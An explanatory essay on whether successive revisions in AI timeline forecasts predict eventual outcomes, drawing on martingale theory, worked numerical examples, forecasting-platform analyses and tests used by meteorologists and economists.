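# Testing whether trends in AI capability forecasts predict slowly arriving outcomes

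## What it would mean for a trend in forecasts to predict an outcome

AI forecasters estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. They draw on surveys of researchers, prediction markets, models of computing power and curves fitted to test results. Many publish new estimates as evidence comes in, and estimates for distant milestones often move several times in the same direction long before anyone can check them. It is an open question whether such a run of changes provides any information about the future beyond what is in the latest estimate.

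Suppose that every January a forecaster names the year by which she thinks AI has a 50% chance of having passed a certain milestone. In 2023 she says 2060, in 2024 she says 2050, in 2025 she says 2042 and in 2026 she says 2036. A colleague has said 2036 all four times. They now give the same year, but should a listener treat their answers differently?

Her steps were ten, eight and six years. If that pattern continued, the next might be four and then two, which would leave her forecast at 2030. Extending the sequence this way conflates three questions that need different evidence.

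### Three questions about one series

The question *Will the next revision also be earlier?* is about the forecaster. She will settle it with her January 2027 forecast, whether or not the milestone ever comes, and anyone with a long enough archive of old forecasts can look for a pattern in the revisions. A yes would be a little strange, because if she can already tell that she will say 2032 next year, it is unclear why she says 2036 now.

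Nobody can tell whether past revisions moved towards the outcome until the outcome is known. If the milestone arrives in 2040, her forecasts will have missed by 20, 10, 2 and 4 years, so the first two revisions moved closer and the third overshot. All three moved closer if it arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2070, all three moved further away, and her error grew from 10 years to 34.

Testing whether forecasts shift before capabilities advance, or only afterwards, requires comparing the dated forecasts with a dated record of what AI could do. Her ten-year revision of January 2024 would be impressive if a large jump in ability followed that summer, but much less so if newspapers had already widely reported the jump in December. Even when forecasts do shift first, the timing can mislead, because forecasts may help cause what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which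 may speed up development.

The answers can differ. A slow learner moves only half as far as the evidence warrants after each new result. His revisions will tend to come in runs and head towards the truth, but each will lag behind the advance that prompted it. Someone who follows the mood of her profession may also produce a long run of revisions, but it will have no tendency to end near the outcome. A forecaster who absorbs every piece of evidence at once will give no clue to the direction of her next revision, although her forecasts should still improve on average. If the slow learner has been moving his forecast earlier and now says 2036, a listener should probably guess an earlier year. The listener should give less weight to 2036 if it comes from the follower of moods, and can accept it as it is from the ideal forecaster. So the run of revisions is useful only to someone who knows, or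 can find out, which sort of forecaster produced it.

People already treat such runs as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of this RAND Corporation report, under human direction and with human fact-checking. It rates "shifted or compressed timelines" high for robustness, the same as trends in computing power, and rates specific predicted dates low. The rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, and the report states explicitly that it does not measure accuracy. The high rating is therefore good evidence that several kinds of forecasters have moved their dates earlier, but weaker evidence that they have moved closer to the right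 answer. This is particularly so because, as the report warns, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and can all be wrong together.

### The basic terms, with their arithmetic

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event happening by a deadline. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 0.60 probability of arriving by the end of 2040, she gives it a 0.40 probability of not arriving by then. Her probabilities for the end of each year form a rising curve, and the median arrival date is the year in which that curve reaches 0.50. If she gives 0.46 for the end of 2035 and 0.50 for the end of 2036, her median is 2036.

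Few people supply the whole curve. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked each respondent for three points and fitted a smooth curve to them. The type of curve they chose always rises to 1 eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come, a weakness they acknowledge.

A median also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on AI fully automating a leading developer's coding work by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is 5 years after his 10% date and more than 52 years before his 90% date. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median where the group's model put it but widened the uncertainty on both sides, a change of mind that a series of medians would not show.

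A forecast revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, where both come from the same source and concern the same event. In the invented series, the last revision is 2036 − 2042 = −6 years. A real example is Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, a revision of somewhat more than a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them.

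Some revisions come from changes to the forecasting model rather than from events. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. It attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence, and part of the shift came from fixing a bug. Such a revision might well make a forecast more accurate, but it would be odd to expect any advance or setback in AI to follow from it.

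Resolution is the ruling, by stated criteria, on whether the event happened, recorded as 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an event with a deadline of 7 July happens on 14 July. It resolves as 0, so someone who gave it a high probability a year ahead scores badly despite having been nearly right.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the resolution, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.60 scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Saying 0.50 to everything earns 0.25 every time, which exposes an awkward fact about median arrival dates. A median of 2036 amounts to a probability of 0.50 by the end of 2036, so by itself it scores 0.25 whatever happens. To test the series one has to pick a fixed deadline and ask what probability the forecaster gave it each year. With invented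 probabilities for the end of 2040, chosen to fit her medians, the result looks like this:

| Forecast made in January | Median arrival date | Probability of arrival by end of 2040 | Brier score if it arrives by then | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2060 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 2050 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 2025 | 2042 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2026 | 2036 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

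Every revision improves her score if the milestone arrives by the end of 2040 and worsens it otherwise. Nobody will know which case applies until the milestone arrives or 2040 ends.

### A trend in forecasts and a fitted trend

The invented series is a trend in forecasts, meaning several revisions in the same direction, and its points are opinions. A fitted trend is a line or curve drawn through measurements of what AI systems can do and extended into the future. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda that shares its main title with the survey, describes a famous example. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997.

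Two measures of present ability matter most for fitted trends today. One is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth recently. At the seven-month rate, a one-hour horizon grows to about 3.3 hours in a year, since 2 to the power 12/7 is 3.28.

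The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A combined score is useful because individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models once they all score high. On MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, the leading models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, and after that their scores were too close to show much difference between them.

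In surveys, AI researchers usually forecast a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 it meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents a weaker "human-level" definition, under which machines together beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A difference between those two sets of answers is therefore not strictly a forecast revision. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a narrower milestone from the AI Futures Project, is an AI that can do all of AI research and development, so that a company could rely on it alone. Its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them has to match that of the best human researcher.

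Fitted trends and trends in forecasts are easy to confuse because forecasts are often built from fitted trends. The AI Futures Project's model starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how far they must rise before AI can take over coding. The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of fitted line. On Kokotajlo's settings, steady exponential growth reaches the Automated Coder in 2034, or in 2030 if the recent doubling time of about four months persists.

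Still, either trend can exist without the other. If time horizons double every seven months, exactly as a forecaster expected, the fitted trend is steep but she has no reason to change her forecasts. She should change them if capability departs from the trend or if she revises her opinion about the level it has to reach. Conversely, a group can revise its dates four times in a row because it keeps fixing its model, while measured capability follows the same curve as before. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore does not establish that forecasts will keep getting earlier.

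### The open question

Zhang and colleagues suggest studying "whether notable changes in forecasts preempt significant advances", that is, whether forecasts shift before capabilities do. An answer could help in predicting breakthroughs. Unusually, their study resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and it matched 49 respondents' HLMI answers from that year with their answers three years later. But two rounds of questions give each person only one revision, which cannot show a trend, let alone whether trends tend to come before advances. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for larger groups and a longer period. A proper test would also need rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as a "notable" change and a "significant" advance, because otherwise anyone looking back could pair a revision with some breakthrough.

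Such a test is hard to run in AI, mainly because the outcomes come late. No forecast of AGI, for example, has yet resolved by any agreed standard. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled experts in two rounds on what AI forecasting research should tackle, how to validate forecasts ranked as the most important question, with a mean score of 4.62 out of 5 from the eight people who scored it.

When something does arrive, people may dispute whether it counts as the predicted outcome. AI abilities are uneven, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In the survey of AI researchers that they cite most, the median for HLMI is 2047 and the median for the full automation of labour is 2116. Tightening the criteria can also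 make changes in forecasts harder to interpret. The 2016 survey asked when various smaller milestones would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, while Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would have achieved them in public, which is far easier to verify. If a date moved later between the two surveys, respondents might have become more pessimistic, or they might have allowed for the delay between a milestone becoming feasible and someone publicly achieving it.

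There are also very few outcomes to test against. AGI, if it comes, arrives once, and a thousand forecasters who all moved their forecasts earlier would share that one result, so it would be impossible to tell shared insight from shared luck. Smaller milestones help only a little, because by January 2022 AI had reached only two of those on the 2016 list, Atari games and poker. It is also unclear how well a good record on near-term progress would predict the accuracy of forecasts that reach decades ahead, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as an open problem.

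## When a run of revisions should continue and when it should not

A forecaster who revises in the same direction year after year is not necessarily making a mistake. Some people think she must be, which would let us judge a series of forecasts by its shape alone instead of waiting for distant outcomes. They argue that she could have seen the next revision coming and made it already. The theorem behind this argument is correct, but it rules out much less than people tend to think.

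### Why a coherent forecaster cannot expect to drift

The theorem concerns the probability of one fixed event, such as a milestone arriving by the end of 2040. Write p(t) for the probability that a forecaster gives it in year t. The argument needs four premises:

1. Her forecast p(t) is her probability for the event given everything she knows in year t.
2. She forgets nothing, so next year she will know all that she knows now, plus whatever she learns in between.
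3. She revises by the rules of probability and expects to go on doing so.
4. Her beliefs fit together, so that her probabilities for what she may learn next year agree with her probability for the event.

Let A be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of A is then simply the probability of the event, which gives

p(t) = E[A given what is known at t]

and the same for p(t+1) a year later. In year t she can work out the expected value of next year's forecast:

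E[p(t+1) given what is known at t] = E[ E[A given what is known at t+1] given what is known at t ]

The law of iterated expectations reduces the right-hand side. It holds that if you take the averages you might come to hold after learning more, and average those over everything you might learn, you get back the average you hold today. So the right-hand side is E[A given what is known at t], which is p(t), and therefore

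p(t) = E[p(t+1) given what is known at t].

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) explain in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that nothing in her past forecasts, including the direction of the last revision, can therefore help predict the average size of the next one. Economists test whether real forecasts have this property.

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone 40% and says she expects to be at 60% next year, meaning that 60% is the average of the forecasts she might hold then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. That average is also a probability for the milestone, implied by her own beliefs. She therefore has two different probabilities for the same event and must give one up. If she is certain that she will be at 60%, a bookmaker can take money from her. Today she sells him a ticket for $40 that pays $100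 if the milestone arrives, and next year she buys it back for $60. Each price looks fair to her at the time, but she loses $20 whether or not the milestone arrives.

Another forecaster is currently at 40%. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she will be at 60% next year and a one-third chance that she will be at zero, perhaps because a decisive experiment is due. She might say that she expects to be at 60%, but her beliefs are consistent because the weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 40%, so the bookmaker can expect no profit from her. The theorem requires her current forecast to equal the average of her possible future forecasts, but it doesn't require upward and downward revisions to be equally likely.

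Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave the theorem the name by which many AI forecasters know it, conservation of expected evidence. In his version a piece of evidence E either turns up or does not, and the probability of a hypothesis H beforehand is

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise your confidence in a hypothesis, not seeing it must lower your confidence, so you can't design an inquiry that will raise your confidence on average. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, adds that a small chance of strong evidence one way must offset a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

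Yudkowsky has also put this more strongly in a Facebook post, which Lewis (2023) quotes in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. He complains of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and treats a random walk as the mark of a sane person. If a random walk here means that steps up and down are equally likely, this standard is much stricter than a martingale. Lewis wrote his essay to rebut it.

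*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an example in which the likely direction of a revision is known in advance. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. She has an 80% chance of revising up by 8 points and a 20% chance of revising down by 32 points, so her expected change is zero (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32 = 6.4).

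The theorem limits the probability of large moves. Carlsmith notes that a coherent forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that her probability will ever grow x-fold. At 1%, she should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever be at 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever be at 10%. Carlsmith applied this to his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he published as 5% in 2021 and more than doubled soon afterwards. In 2021 he should have thought such a rise less than 50% likely. He doubts that the evidence he saw between the two estimates was strong enough to justify the change. He mostly concludes that the old number was wrong, and he warns against keeping an old estimate merely to look consistent.

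Coherence also limits how often a forecaster can expect to reverse direction, though she may well expect a long run of revisions one way. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considered a forecaster who thinks she will go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can have a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so she should give the whole sequence a probability below 0.5%.

### A constant yearly chance

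The theorem covers probabilities but not median arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster knows that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is 0.9 to the power n, which falls to one half at n = 6.6, so in January 2026 her median is about the middle of 2032. If the milestone does not arrive in 2026, the chance is still 10% a year, and her median is again 6.6 years away, now in 2033. Until the milestone arrives, she can predict each January, with 90% confidence, that her median will be a year later by the following January.

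Her probability for a fixed deadline behaves differently, though it also moves in a predictable direction. The chance of arrival within the ten years to the end of 2035 starts at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. As long as nothing happens, her forecasts look like this:

| Forecast made in January | Median arrival date | Probability of arrival by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2032 | 65% |
| 2027 | mid-2033 | 61% |
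| 2028 | mid-2034 | 57% |
| 2029 | mid-2035 | 52% |
| 2030 | mid-2036 | 47% |
| 2031 | mid-2037 | 41% |

The right-hand column comes from a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The commenter asked about rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The probabilities in the column satisfy the martingale property exactly, although they look like those of a forecaster who is slow to admit that she was wrong. Over the first five years there is a 41% chance that the event happens, which takes her probability to 1, and a 59% chance that it does not, which takes it to 0.41. The average is 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.65, which is her starting probability. The table shows a steady decline because it covers only the case in which the event does not happen. Every published series on a milestone that has not yet arrived also covers only that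 case.

The median does not balance in this way. Suppose each arrival is dated to the end of the year in which it falls. Next year, there is a 10% chance she will know that the milestone came one year after she started, and a 90% chance her median will be 7.6 years after she started. The average of these is 6.9 years, which is later than the 6.6 she began with. Her *mean* arrival date does balance, since it starts at 10 years and 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. But forecasters usually publish medians, partly because anyone who thinks the milestone may never come cannot state a mean.

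How fast a median recedes depends on the shape of the forecaster's beliefs. If she is nearly sure that the milestone will fall between 2038 and 2042, she learns almost nothing from an uneventful 2026, and her median should stay where it is. Whatever the shape, uneventful time alone does not bring the date closer, so the forecaster who went from 2060 to 2036 in three years must have been responding to evidence or to a change of mind about evidence she already had.

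A chart can mislead by plotting the chance of arrival within the *next* ten years. In the example this chance stays at 65% for ever, but each January's figure concerns a different event, so changes between the figures are not revisions. A chart can also mislead by plotting log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Another commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proves that log-odds are not in general a martingale even when the probabilities are. In Carlsmith's example the log-odds of 42% are −0.32, while the average of next year's log-odds is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2.20) = −0.44. The forecaster would therefore appear to expect a fall, even though she expects no change in her probability on average.

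### Many small steps and a rare large one

The die is one case of a skewed belief, in which a forecaster expects many small moves in one direction and allows for a rare large move in the other. A belief can be skewed even without a deadline. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski imagines someone who is nearly sure of a universal law. A single counterexample would destroy her belief, so each observation that fits the law must raise her confidence slightly. Since she expects such observations, she is as confident that her belief will grow as she is in the law itself.

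Lewis argues that some skew of this sort is normal whenever a forecaster leans to one side and expects to learn more. He imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France in January 2022, matching the combined Metaculus forecast at the time. Most of what he has seen presumably favours Macron, so the next piece of news probably will too. Good news might take him to 63% and bad news to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, his expected forecast stays at 60%, since 2/3 × 63 + 1/3 × 54 = 60. If good news keeps coming, his forecast will rise steadily, and each step will be justified because he had treated good news as likely but not certain.

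Such runs can be longer than people expect. In the die example, a perfectly rational forecaster has a 59% chance of revising downwards five times in a row and a 35% chance of revising downwards all ten times. If each step were as likely to go up as down, the chance of ten downward revisions in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Counting the steps in one direction is therefore a poor way to detect an incoherent forecaster. A fair check has to take into account the size of the steps and include the series that ended in a jump.

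Forecasts of dates are especially prone to skew, because a future milestone can be at most a few years early but may be centuries late. Suppose a forecaster's mean arrival date is 2040. She thinks it 90% likely that current methods will pass their next test, which would move her mean to 2030, and 10% likely that they will hit a barrier, which would move it to 2130. Her forecast is coherent, since 0.9 × 2030 + 0.1 × 2130 = 2040, even though she is 90% sure that her next one will be ten years earlier. Augenblick and Rabin prove a general result: for any series of expected values, there is some way for evidence to arrive that makes a rational person almost certain to hold exactly that series. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far a run can go, but dates have no such limits. So a list of mean dates, without any indication of their spread, can never show that a forecaster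 is irrational, however regular the list looks.

Lewis's point might suggest that a coherent forecaster will at least tend to move towards whatever she already thinks likely. Carlsmith believes this is usually true, but he gives a counterexample from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile from here. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of killing you. Your chance of dying is now 8%, and you are 80% sure that in a mile it will rise to 10%, so you expect to become more worried about something that you expect not to happen.

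Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI have this form. Someone may believe that AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and that, if it does, it carries a small risk of catastrophe that nobody can rule out in advance. She should expect her estimate of the risk to rise as AGI approaches and to fall later if all goes well. The rise has to be modest, like the two-point rise in the boat example. If someone in the boat puts the risk at 50% when the sign fails to appear, she has either learned something surprising about the waterfall or never believed her earlier estimates.

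### Crowds that change and crowds that lag

The theorem applies to one person with one growing stock of knowledge. Survey medians and platform averages combine forecasts from many people, and they can drift even when no one in the group makes a mistake.

Suppose five members of a panel of ten say 2050 and five say 2035, so the mean and the median are both 2042.5. The next year, two of the 2050 group drop out and two newcomers who say 2035 replace them. The mean falls to 2039.5 and the median falls seven and a half years to 2035, although nobody has changed their forecast. If the people who become interested in AI forecasting are those who expect AI soon, replacements like these could continue for years.

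Economists have the same problem with their forecasts. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn that a series of average forecasts mixes changes of opinion with changes in the panel's membership. They documented this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel, so the problem affects even a well-organised survey. They recommend following individuals or, where an average is necessary, using a sub-panel with fixed members. By this standard, the answers of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched across two surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of a change of mind than any comparison of the two surveys' overall medians.

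An average forecast can also drift because some forecasters have not updated. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested this explanation for a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day early in a war. For example, a hundred people have put an event at 80% when news arrives that lowers its probability to 10%. None of them return to the site, but ten newcomers a day enter 10%. The plain average falls to 74% after one day, 57% after five and 45% after ten. Anyone could predict that it will keep falling, and could see where it is heading by looking at only the newest forecasts.

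Metaculus publishes a median, which resists this effect somewhat. In the analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise on one day was usually followed by a slight fall on the next, probably because small crowds are noisy. Only the questions with the most predictions showed momentum, and it was gone within two days. The author's rough estimate of the correlation between successive days' changes on those questions was perhaps 0.1. A day or two of momentum on questions about current events is not much evidence about AGI estimates that people revisit once a year. These results do weaken the idea that crowds in general update too slowly.

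### Forecasters who lag and forecasters who learn

When a forecaster updates too slowly, her past revisions help predict her later ones. For example, if news warrants a move from 40% to 60% and she covers half the remaining distance each year, she goes to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. Her revisions break the third premise of the theorem because she does not respond fully to what she knows. Someone who understands her habit can make a better forecast by going straight to 60%.

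Telling a laggard apart from a coherent forecaster with skewed beliefs takes more than one series of forecasts. Lewis proposes checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A coherent forecaster's late forecasts are as well calibrated as her early ones. A laggard becomes increasingly underconfident as a question goes on, so events she later puts at 80% happen more than 80% of the time. The check needs a large record of resolved questions, which no forecaster of AGI has. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters usually do the opposite and overreact to recent news. Augenblick and Rabin's data fit this guess. More than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events moved, on average, 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. If a listener knows nothing else about a forecaster, this is a reason to doubt that her last few revisions were too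 small.

Economic forecasters may also produce trends because they are still learning what process generates the data. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) propose this in *Learning about the Long Run* to explain why professional forecasters make errors that persist from one period to the next and that their own revisions help to predict. They find the common explanation, that news reaches forecasters late or in blurred form, implausible for professionals who watch the data constantly. When they simulated forecasters who started with reasonable beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability, the simulations reproduced the main anomalies in forecasts of interest rates and of American economic growth.

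This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over all the worlds the forecaster thinks possible, whereas we observe only one. Suppose she gives equal chances to a world of fast AI progress and a world of slow progress, and each year brings a sign that points to the right world 60% of the time. In the first year, a sign of fast progress raises her probability of the fast world from 50% to 60%, and a sign of slow progress lowers it to 40%. If the world is fast, her average forecast after one year is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52%, and it will keep rising. If the world is slow, the average is 48% and will keep falling. Across both worlds the average is 50%, as the theorem requires. Someone looking back from the fast world will see that her forecasts tended to rise but always fell short, although she made no mistake she could have known about.

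This problem is worse for slow-moving features of the world, because each year reveals so little about them. In slides for a 2022 talk, Farmer and colleagues warn that tests of rationality can mislead even with 50 years of data. A run of revisions produced by learning gives a listener no reason to extrapolate it. When the forecaster has reached 60%, her evidence supports 60%, and only someone with better reasons to believe in the fast world should go higher.

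### How far is all the way?

If you can see where your opinion is heading, the obvious advice is to adopt that opinion now. The Alignment Forum's version of the wiki entry includes the line "Once you know your destination, you are already there." Carlsmith mentions a blunter form from the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, who told people to "just update all the way, bro".

The advice is sound when someone can say what opinion they would move to and why. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who puts the risk from AI below one in a thousand because the argument has not appeared in a leading scientific journal. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will appear within ten years, and that she would then put the risk above 1%, this possibility alone requires her estimate to be above one in a thousand today. His own 5% estimate failed a similar check. It rested partly on a 65% chance that sufficiently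 advanced systems would exist by 2070, so it implied a risk of only about 8% once they did. When he imagined facing such systems, he was far more worried than that. In both cases, the size of the correction depends on a particular future event, its probability and the opinion that would follow it.

A past trend supplies none of these. The invented forecaster is now at 2036 after steps of ten, eight and six years, and she ends at 2030 only if each step continues to be two years shorter than the last. But a forecaster who lags by closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap takes steps that shrink by a fixed *proportion*. Her second step was 80% of her first, and if every step from now on is 80% of the one before, she has 24 years still to go and ends at 2012. If the ratio is instead that of her last two steps, 75%, she ends at 2018. Both dates had already passed without the milestone. Even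 if she lags, three revisions are compatible with almost any final date, and the right remaining distance is zero if she is coherent and negative if she overreacts.

Extrapolating a run of revisions too far makes a forecast less accurate. On the fifth January of the die example, the forecast has fallen from 65% to 47%, and an observer might jump straight to 0%. The milestone still has a 47% chance of arriving by the deadline, so the observer's expected Brier score is 0.47, against 0.25 for a forecaster who stays at 47%.

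Errors of this sort can look like foresight. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and a bolder forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those the crowd gradually moves towards the forecaster, so he can claim to have been ahead of it. But the one miss raises his average Brier score to 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090. (Lewis's figures are twice as large because his version of the score counts both outcomes.) Someone who has watched the consensus on AI move towards his view several times may likewise be overconfident, and he can't tell until enough of the events resolve.

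A forecaster can also foresee a revision correctly and be right not to make it. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying who knows that, once on board, she will think a crash much more likely than she does now. She can predict the direction and even the size of the change, but her calmer estimate on the ground is the better one. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that she overreacts to impressive product launches for a month or so can expect her dates to move earlier after the next one, but she should not change them now.

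## How weather forecasters and economists test revisions

Testing whether a forecaster's revisions tend to be too small or too large requires many of her old forecasts and, for some tests, the outcomes. Weather forecasters and economists have had plenty of both for decades and have tested whether a forecast that has been moving in one direction will keep moving that way.

### The d(prog)/dt rule

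Weather services run their models several times a day, so they forecast the temperature at noon on Friday many times. Suppose successive runs have given 3°C, 4°C and 5°C. A forecaster might extrapolate the trend and predict 6°C. Meteorologists call this rule of thumb d(prog)/dt, the change in the prognosis over time. In *Practical Applications of Extrapolated dProg/dt in AWIPS*, Colin gives a reason why it might work. Each run starts from an estimate of the current weather, which may contain errors left over from the previous run. If each run corrects only some of those errors, the forecasts will move gradually towards the correct temperature.

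The rule is hard to test because weather services keep changing their models, and a pattern in one version's forecasts may disappear in the next. *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb* (Hamill, 2003) avoided this problem by using a fixed version of the medium-range model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, with forecasts covering 23 years of past weather. Hamill examined January to March forecasts of temperature about a mile above sea level at selected places, 2,070 days in all, and found that extending the trend across successive forecasts for the same time added little to the latest forecast.

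Forecasters also tend to trust the latest run more when it agrees with the runs before it. Hamill found that the amount of disagreement between recent weather forecasts gave only a little information about how accurate the latest one was. If the same is true of AI forecasts, the colleague's steadiness in saying 2036 four times, while the invented forecaster moved there from 2060, is only a weak reason to trust him.

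Hamill's result covers one variable in one season. Colin tested a different model, the American regional model called Eta, on 124 runs in July and August 2001, and mixed each forecast with the one before it:

blend = a × newer forecast + (1 − a) × older forecast

The blend equals the newer forecast when a = 1. When a = 2, it continues the trend in a straight line, so a forecast of 3 followed by one of 5 gives 7. Any value of a below 1 moves the blend back towards the older run. For each run, Colin looked for the value of a that would have brought the blend closest to the actual weather.

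If d(prog)/dt worked, the best weight on the newer forecast would usually be above 1. For 12-hour forecasts of a standard measure of high-altitude pressure across the United States, it was below 1 in at least 120 of the 124 runs. The newer forecast had nearly always moved too far from the older one, and a blend of about five-eighths newer and three-eighths older was about 5% more accurate than the newer forecast alone. For temperature nearer the ground, the actual weather went against the trend in about 105 runs, and blending improved accuracy by under 2%. The pattern weakened at longer range. In the western United States, the pressure trend between the 48-hour and 36-hour forecasts continued in about half the runs.

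All these gains rely on hindsight, since nobody knows the best value of a in advance. When Colin used the average value of a instead, 20 of 62 blends for the western states were worse than the newer forecast alone, one of them by 33%. Colin concludes that the trends contain little information, although for the first twelve hours opposing the latest trend is usually better than following it. This may be because averaging two forecasts with partly different errors often improves accuracy, and averaging a new forecast with an old one always moves it back against the trend.

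Meteorologists can test whether trends in forecast revisions predict outcomes because they observe new weather every day and can run a fixed model over decades of past weather. Someone who forecasts the date of AGI every January would need 23 years to make 23 forecasts, and would change their methods along the way. The closest equivalent to a fixed weather model would be a fixed formula applied to the data available at each past date, but this would test the formula rather than the people who publish forecasts.

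### Comparing revisions with earlier revisions

Economists usually have far fewer outcomes than meteorologists, so they have looked for tests that get more out of the forecasts themselves. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a standard called weak efficiency: a forecaster should at least have made full use of her own past forecasts. If she has, her earlier revisions cannot help predict her next revision or her eventual error. To check the part about revisions, write F(t) for her forecast of a fixed event at time t and R(t) for the revision F(t) − F(t−1), and fit

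R(t) = α + β × R(t−1) + noise.

The test requires successive forecasts of the same events, but not their outcomes. If β is zero, the last revision doesn't help predict the next. If β is positive, revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and if it is negative, they tend to reverse. The forecaster who should have gone straight from 40% to 60% but instead covered half the remaining distance each year made revisions of 10, 5 and 2.5 points. Each revision is half the one before, so her β is 0.5.

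Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation. This is the best evidence that trends in forecasts can continue, and it comes from professionals forecasting quantities that change over years, which is more like AI forecasting than predicting Friday's temperature is. The tests are not independent, however, because economic forecasters all live through the same recessions and oil shocks. A positive β may also mean that the forecasters were still learning how the economy works, like those in Farmer and colleagues' simulations, rather than that they were careless.

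The test needs a large archive of revisions. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions, made between 1978 and 1982, to the consensus forecast and the forecasts of four major forecasters. Clements (1997) shows in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that pooling revisions across many events helps when there are only a few forecasts of each. However, pooling assumes that a forecaster revises in the same way on every topic. Someone may be slow to revise her forecasts of robotics and hasty about language models, and the pooled β could then be near zero.

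Meteorologists have borrowed this approach to measure how "jumpy" their forecasts are. *Measuring the quality of updating high resolution time-lagged ensemble probability forecasts*, by Fowler, Jensen and colleagues, combines the correlation between successive revisions with a runs test, which ignores the size of the revisions. The runs test marks each upward revision + and each downward one −, then counts the unbroken stretches of the same sign. For example, the series +++++−−−−++ has three stretches. If there are far fewer stretches than a random shuffle of the same signs would give, the revisions tend to keep going in the same direction.

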